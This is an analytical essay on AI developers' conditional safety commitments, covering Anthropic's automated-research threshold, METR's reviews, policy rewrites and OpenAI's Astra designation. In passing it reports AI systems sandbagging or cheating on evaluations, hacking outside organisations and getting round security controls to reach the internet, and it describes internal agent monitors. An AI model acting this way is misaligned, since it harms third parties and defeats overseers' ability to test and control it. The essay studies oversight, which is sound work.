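A model can fail a test it is able to pass if the testers do too little *elicitation*, which means drawing out an ability by varying the instructions, supplying tools and allowing many attempts. If a model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, testers who try ten times have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a user who tries 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

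A finding that a capability is absent also goes out of date. After a model is released, people discover better instructions and build better tools, so they may get the same model to do something in September that nobody could in March. Further training can also make the model more capable.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. The conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI's answers being true and partly on the model's written reasoning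 reflecting what it was doing. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

A model's failure on a test for a dangerous capability is more reassuring the more often the test would detect that capability if the model had it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance, before testing, that the model has the capability. If the test detects it 95 per cent of the time when it is present, a failure reduces that chance to about 2 per cent. If poor elicitation lowers the detection rate to 70 per cent, a failure reduces the chance only to about 11 per cent. The developer has to guess the detection rate because it usually has no model known to be dangerous on which to try the test.

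### Safeguards without a finding

A developer that can't rule out a capability can apply the safeguards anyway, a practice known as *precautionary triggering*. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. It had not determined that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it could not rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

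In both cases, doubt counted in favour of safeguards. But filters block some legitimate questions about biology, and a developer that already has safeguards has less reason to find out whether the model needs them.

The developer must also establish that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the filters that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Throughout that time, the company acted as if the dangerous capability might be present, but failed to notice that its protection was incomplete. It disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse.

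Caution was easier for both companies because they could still release their products. A developer has more to lose from a positive finding if the safeguards are expensive or would delay a release. It then benefits from every judgement that keeps the result below the threshold, such as spending fewer hours on elicitation or demanding stronger proof. This can happen without anyone lying, since a team under pressure may check a positive result three times and accept a negative one at once. The bias can also run the other way, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. The bias depends largely on what the finding would force the company to do.

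### Four definitions of automated research

Anthropic worries about automated research because a company that hands more of its work to AI gets its next model sooner, and that model can then do more of the work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build its successor. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful versions of themselves without human help.

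Until February 2026, the lower threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The policy also had a higher threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. The lower threshold was hard to apply because Anthropic had to decide whether a model could replace a person, and its evidence included a survey of its own staff.

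METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its survey nearly useless as evidence of the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that there was very little risk of automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

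METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, already had a threshold based on speed, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to progress, not researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, in informal Slack polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster but leaves the other half, such as waiting for a training run, unchanged, the whole job goes only about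 1.8 times faster.

Even the effect on productivity is disputed. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

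Since the July revision, AI that only keeps progress from slowing has not counted as crossing the threshold. Suppose new ideas had become so hard to find that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI restored it. AI would have doubled the speed of progress compared with a company without it, but models would be improving no faster than before. The revision makes sense if the danger comes from progress that outpaces safety work, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

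### The August finding and METR's review

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models up to 15 July. In the public version, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged, but that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown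 calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Readers needed that information to judge whether the commitment was about to apply.

In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning that a developer should prepare for faster change, and a model can cross it without being dangerous itself.

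### Eleven weeks with the internal data

On the same day METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held around 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

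Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They fitted a trend to the scores of successive Anthropic models and found that its slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, affected the result considerably. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. An outsider who tracked only public releases would have missed part of the change.

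The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not METR's analytical choices. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

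The baseline is also questionable. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger. But researchers probably had some help from AI then too, so the comparison would understate how much faster they work than they would without AI.

METR combined the benchmarks with other evidence, much of it confidential. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have easily checked results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended research, where a person must decide which question is worth asking.

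### An estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

The small difference between an acceleration of 1.9 and one of 2 compounds into a large difference in progress. In Anthropic's own example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year and a doubled rate is an 81-fold gain. If the benchmark index tracked such gains exactly, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean a 65-fold gain, and the ends of METR's interval would mean gains of 27-fold and about 470-fold. This evidence therefore can't establish whether Anthropic's gain was above or below 81-fold.

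If the interval is treated as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9 and an upper half that tails off towards 2.8, the chance that the true rate is at least 2 is roughly 40 per cent. Whether the commitment applies depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove.

| Burden of proof | What the benchmark estimate implies |
|---|---|
| The duty applies unless the developer can rule out a doubling | It applies, because the interval reaches 2.8 |
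| The duty applies if a doubling is more likely than not | It narrowly fails to apply, at about 40 per cent |
| The duty applies only if someone proves a doubling | It does not apply, because the interval starts at 1.5 |
| The duty applies at a safety margin of 1.5 | It almost certainly applies |

The same evidence could therefore support any of the public positions people took in 2026. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe it had reached a factor of 2, METR called a crossing plausible, and Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Anthropic had treated this threshold as it treated the one for biological weapons in May 2025, admitting that a doubling was plausible would have been enough to trigger the commitment.

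If progress is twice as fast as before, a developer that waits six months for better data to narrow the interval will meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in a year. The tests may also become less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

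### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Under Anthropic's definition, automation must cause the doubling. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was subjective. If so, AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and would on its own have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the rate while supplying 80 per cent of the increase, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25, which is inside METR's interval but well above its central estimate. If the definition requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason, 80 per cent is more than enough to make AI the main reason.

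CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thought factors besides AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Rodriguez relays the argument that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much AI contributed.

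Anthropic's measurements of who does the work are consistent with Claude contributing a large share of research progress, but they don't establish that it does. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. A model could lead a quarter of the tasks and still add little to progress if people did the ones that mattered most. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

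### What Anthropic expected next

The threshold also counts as met if Anthropic expects a doubling. This condition is much easier to satisfy, because the rate needs to rise only about 5 per cent from 1.9. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Researchers also told METR of "signs of life" from AI working autonomously on model training.

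Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on whether each improvement in AI produces enough further improvement without more computing power. Anthropic's threshold does not require answering this harder question, since a modest further acceleration would be enough to meet it.

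Forecasts of this kind have been poor, and the recent errors have been underestimates. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A threshold that includes expectations can give earlier warning than one based on measurements alone, but it depends more on the forecaster's judgement.

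On 5 November Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected of future models, so it did not have to settle whether progress had already doubled.

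### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could disclose that it had seen this material and that its conclusions depended on it. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

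McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because a safety disclosure that accelerates every developer would defeat its purpose. But it also means that a company has more reason to hide the evidence as it gets closer to this threshold. Giving a regulator confidential access would avoid this conflict, though the public would still have to trust the regulator.

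METR also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. These disclosures help readers judge the evaluators, but they don't help readers judge the missing evidence.

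### What crossing the threshold requires

Once the threshold is crossed, the policy's two promises to delay apply, subject to what competitors are doing, but Anthropic is not obliged to stop. The policy also then requires a full outside review when a risk report leaves out information that researchers need. This requirement would have mattered less if METR had been able to publish what it saw.

Anthropic also planned to have specific protections ready by this point. Rodriguez describes them as serious steps to make its models harder to steal, and monitoring of everything inside its AI development. Some monitoring was already running in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Business Today, one monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed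 the records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed.

Anthropic made its finding after removing its broader promise to pause, so it had less to lose by announcing that it had met the threshold. The company was also preparing that month to go public, and investors might have taken the news as a warning or as proof of a technical lead. Developers may report more honestly on a threshold with mild consequences, but such a threshold also protects people less when a developer admits to crossing it.

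## What AI developers did as their thresholds came near

In 2023 Anthropic made a general promise to pause. It widened the exceptions in 2024 and dropped the promise in February 2026, before announcing in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at its highest level of danger unless safeguards were ready. In September 2026 it placed a model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Both companies stopped or delayed work several times during 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong or their managers chose to.

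### An exception that grew

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception to the pause only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, and AI would help stop it. A rival's carelessness or lead alone would not have justified an exception.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection. The exception no longer required the rival to be malicious or catastrophe to be close. In return, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

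A reader could easily have missed the broader exception in the 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy. The list of notable changes for that edition, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), does not mention the exception and describes the edition as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

The 2024 edition also loosened some triggers. The first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and no longer thought these abilities called for the stricter standard. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold, because the science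 of testing could not support such a precise figure. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also gave the company more room to conclude that no duty had been triggered.

### When the promise to delay switches off

Holden Karnofsky, who had done much to popularise if-then commitments, led the February 2026 rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

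One of the two promises to delay that replaced it applies when Anthropic is alone in the lead with a model past the automated-research threshold. The duty to delay starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence about its rivals, but it ends as soon as the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if it has not yet contained the risk. The policy does not say how long a significant lead is.

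To illustrate how much delay this could produce, suppose Anthropic stops improving its models while its rivals continue, so that each month of delay shortens its lead by a month. Suppose also that it considers a lead of three months or less insignificant.

| Lead at the start | Longest delay promised | If the safety work takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | Anthropic finishes it |
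| 8 months | 5 months | Anthropic finishes it |
| 4 months | 1 month | The promise ends with three months of work left |
| 2 months | None | The promise never applies |

The promise therefore commits Anthropic to give up part of its lead for safety, but never requires it to fall behind. Either a working safeguard or a rival's progress would end the delay, so it could end while the model was still as dangerous as at the start.

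Once the lead is gone, Anthropic's other promise to delay could apply, but not if even one competitor is careless. Under a third commitment, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot control the risk alone. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. But Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". The 2024 footnote would already have released the company from its promise to pause if it did arise, so competition alone does not explain why Anthropic needed to drop the promise.

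Williams and Freund give a better explanation. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even if it was adding a lot. They would rather it changed the policy openly. However, using the footnote would have been visible, because it involved a named threshold and a claim that a rival was passing it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go ahead without a strong safety argument unless one of the two competitive situations applies.

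The second argument concerned security. Anthropic pointed to RAND's highest level of protection for model weights, which is designed to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND called "currently not possible". A promise to wait for impossible security would be a promise to stop indefinitely, much as California's ban became indefinite when the federal waste programme stalled. But the standard that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry was roughly the level below, which would be very expensive for a company acting alone. There is a good case for rewriting a promise if the safeguard is impossible, but not merely because it is expensive, since the company had promised to bear that expense.

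Anthropic also found its thresholds less useful than it had hoped. It had expected crossing one to alert governments and other companies to the danger. Instead, its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness over regulation. It says it could have defined the missing higher standards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but chose not to because that would have defeated their purpose.

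A final argument was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 fits this argument, but it is only one case, and METR had already published evidence for the same conclusion.

### Did Anthropic break a public promise?

Critics say that Anthropic took credit for a firmer promise than it was prepared to keep. The company had publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

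Anthropic followed its own procedure and did not breach the text of its policy. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model that the policy then in force required it to hold back, and each edition could be amended. But engineers and legislators may already have made decisions based on the pause, which is the harm that the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The critics are therefore right that people lost something they had reason to count on.

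Writing for GovAI, Williams and Freund gave the rewrite a mixed verdict. They disliked it at first, chiefly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. If Anthropic instead admits to high risk in a report while defending a release, the effect will not be the same. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

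Their view became more favourable after a closer reading. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and its new risk reports would cover models used only inside the company, which can be dangerous before any release. But they thought it could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it deployed very capable models. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for laws to solve it. Amodei partly addressed this criticism that autumn by proposing legislation.

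One proposal for judging such changes is that a company should keep the commitments it would have made years earlier, before it knew which would be burdensome. It could then replace a badly designed test, because it would have wanted a better one, but it could not drop a rule just because the rule had become hard to follow. However, the company itself has to say what it would have promised, and it has an interest in the answer.

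Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed dangerous rivals and excused the company from its commitments only in an extreme emergency, so Anthropic probably would not have accepted ordinary competition as a reason to go ahead at the time. The policy also left the highest safeguards undefined. Anthropic might have promised less if it had known that no single company could achieve the strongest security.

### Safeguards that arrived as promised

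Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse, known as ASL-3, are the best evidence that a promise changed what a developer did. The company says it built more accurate filters to comply. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky also stresses how much effort the protections took. He led the rewrite and had a reason to stress this, because the effort supports his case against promising more, but his account agrees with the company's.

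The commitment had become somewhat easier to meet by the time it applied. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated the protections, Anthropic changed the security half of the standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This is a reasonable account of that threat, but the company put it in writing only when the standard was about to take effect.

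OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic says that some developers also installed filters to block content about biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent without waiting for proof that the product was dangerous. No one can say how much of this the written policies caused, because a company that sells to schools and businesses has good reasons to stop its product from explaining how to make a weapon, regardless of any promise it has made.

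A more recent promise is easier to check because it did not depend on any capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. By the end of November, the company had brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

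In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi calls this commitment excellent but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same one, has provided the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The commitment probably widened evaluators' access, but METR already had some and had begun studying Anthropic's internal data in August, before the commitment was made.

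### OpenAI places a model at its highest level

The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions that Anthropic's clauses lack. OpenAI says it would relax its requirements only after confirming that the danger had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and determining that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

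| Policy | What a rival must do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threaten an imminent global catastrophe through reckless development | Loosen its restrictions | AI must be useful in stopping the rival |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
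| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and stay more protective |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Come close enough that Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | End a delay before the risk is contained | Board and trust approve the risk report if rivals' risks weigh heavily in the decision |

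There is no sign that OpenAI used its clause in 2026, and it would have had to say so.

GPT-6 Astra put the framework to the test that summer. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards even during development, or stop developing the model.

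On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, and OpenAI said the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

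OpenAI did what an if-then commitment is supposed to make a developer do. It acted on a suspicion, restricted its own staff as well as its customers, and released the model once the company itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient. The release began less than four weeks after the first warning.

People outside OpenAI also cannot tell how much of this the framework caused. Less than three weeks before the August warning, OpenAI had announced that its own AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. After that attack, any sensible company would have tightened its controls on a model that was even better at hacking, with or without a framework. The framework may have determined which controls OpenAI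 chose and how soon it applied them.

### The pauses of 2026

| Period in 2026 | What the company stopped or delayed | Best-supported reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of Mythos | Management's choice |
| August | OpenAI: work on Astra under weaker controls | Framework and incident together |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Incident |
| Summer | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Incident |
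| September | OpenAI: training of its most powerful models | Incident; the framework may also have required it |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Management's choice, after researchers raised concerns |
| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Management's choice, after finding its safeguards inadequate |
| November to January | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | Management's choice |

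Incidents prompted most of the summer's halts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier training exercises for several weeks.

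In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If that model was at the Critical level, the framework would also have required a halt, because the incident showed that the safeguards used in development had failed. The incident was reason enough to stop, and OpenAI might have done so without any framework.

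OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, when the product was nearly ready, after its own researchers had raised safety concerns. It said that it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Applying the framework might have led to the same result, but OpenAI's stated reason was the model's behaviour rather than a crossed threshold.

### Did Anthropic pause its releases too?

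News reports on 30 November disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) treated the training delay as a pause in the model's release. Johnson wrote that the company was holding back its latest model for six weeks to develop new protections. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described a release pause and a training delay as separate steps.

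Amodei's essay supports the last version. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until Anthropic could improve its filters against misuse, and that this delayed some launches. He adds that the company had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Both steps are separate from the six-week delay, which concerns a model whose initial training had not yet started.

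*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei's passage on the release pause gives no dates and does not name the models affected, so the pause may have begun after those releases or covered only more capable models.

The release pause looks more like an if-then commitment in action than anything else Anthropic did that autumn. The company decided that more capable models needed better filters, found that its own fell short, and waited. But its written policy promised only protections at least as strong as the existing ones, so it seems to have applied a stricter standard than it had committed to. Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year. Amodei later wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead"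 (quoted in Tech Trenches). The policy that took effect in late February imposed no automatic delay, although the company may have decided to hold Mythos back under the previous policy.

### Six weeks before the next model

Delaying initial training gave Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and to make its models follow their intended principles more reliably. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing its training data and exercises, and had begun requiring specially restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive work.

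Neither of the policy's promises to delay seems to have required this delay. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. After the summer's incidents, it could hardly have had strong evidence that every rival had contained its risks either. The decision also appears to predate the November announcement about automated research. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month.

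Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, which is consistent with what is known about Anthropic. The delay was therefore management's choice, though a rival's accident had influenced Amodei. In his September essay he gave that accident, the Hugging Face attack, as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was how fast AI had begun to speed up its own development. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

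Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. If its models were improving at twice their former rate, as METR estimated, six weeks would bring roughly as much progress as twelve weeks used to. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects and kept releasing products that were already in development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors thought the delay would not hurt the company.

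Tech Trenches also questions whether outsiders can verify the delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company's new 14-day waiting period is also hard for outsiders to verify. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Much research could count as either, and the company decides how to classify it.

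Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This is a small pledge to wait until a condition is met, but Anthropic has published no measure of success, and the only judge is Anthropic itself, which wants to start training. Amodei's larger promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, depends even more on the company's own judgement. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if it needed to stop.

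## What makes a conditional commitment harder to drop

In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress on safety to start training its next model. It could have made a firmer promise by letting someone else decide, or by accepting a penalty for starting too soon. Terms like these make a commitment harder to drop, but they also take away freedom that the promiser may later have good reason to use.

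### Who decides, and what happens when nobody is sure

An outside body can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. The developer gives that body the model and the relevant records, and must accept its decision. This takes time and exposes commercial secrets. It fails if the outside body depends on the developer for money or access, or if nothing requires it to decide. California's utilities had to wait for federal agencies that lost nothing by delaying. A commitment should therefore set a deadline for the decision and specify what happens if the outside body misses it.

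The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September have a weaker role. Amodei wants them to help assess how a company trains its models, as well as check its safety practices. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that, under his plan, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. They could therefore expose a broken promise but not stop a model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, without the state authority that bank supervisors have.

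Drafters must also decide whether to restrict the developer when the evidence is unclear. Doing so gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, whereas leaving it free gives it a reason not to test thoroughly. But restricting developers whenever there is doubt can hold back many harmless models. Suppose five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the others. It would flag about 14 models, two-thirds of them harmless. Giving those models a second, independent test of the same quality and releasing the ones that pass would leave about one harmless model on hold, but it would also release one in 20 of the dangerous models that the first test had caught.

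### Amendments, penalties and rivals

A notice period delays any weakening of a promise. If weaker wording took effect only after 90 days, staff, customers and legislators could object while the old rule still applied. Stricter wording could take effect at once. The delay would force the developer to keep using a badly designed test for three more months. The developer could also evade the notice rule by announcing weaker wording long before any model came near the threshold, so the old text should keep applying to models already in training. Outside approval is a stronger check, because the outsider can refuse. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy, but it does not need the trust's approval.

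In the signing model, a penalty raises *c*, the loss from breaking the pledge. It deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is larger than the gain from going ahead. If skipping a delay is worth $1 billion and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the fine must be more than $2 billion. Large penalties also encourage lawyers to keep the promise narrow, so that fewer actions would breach it.

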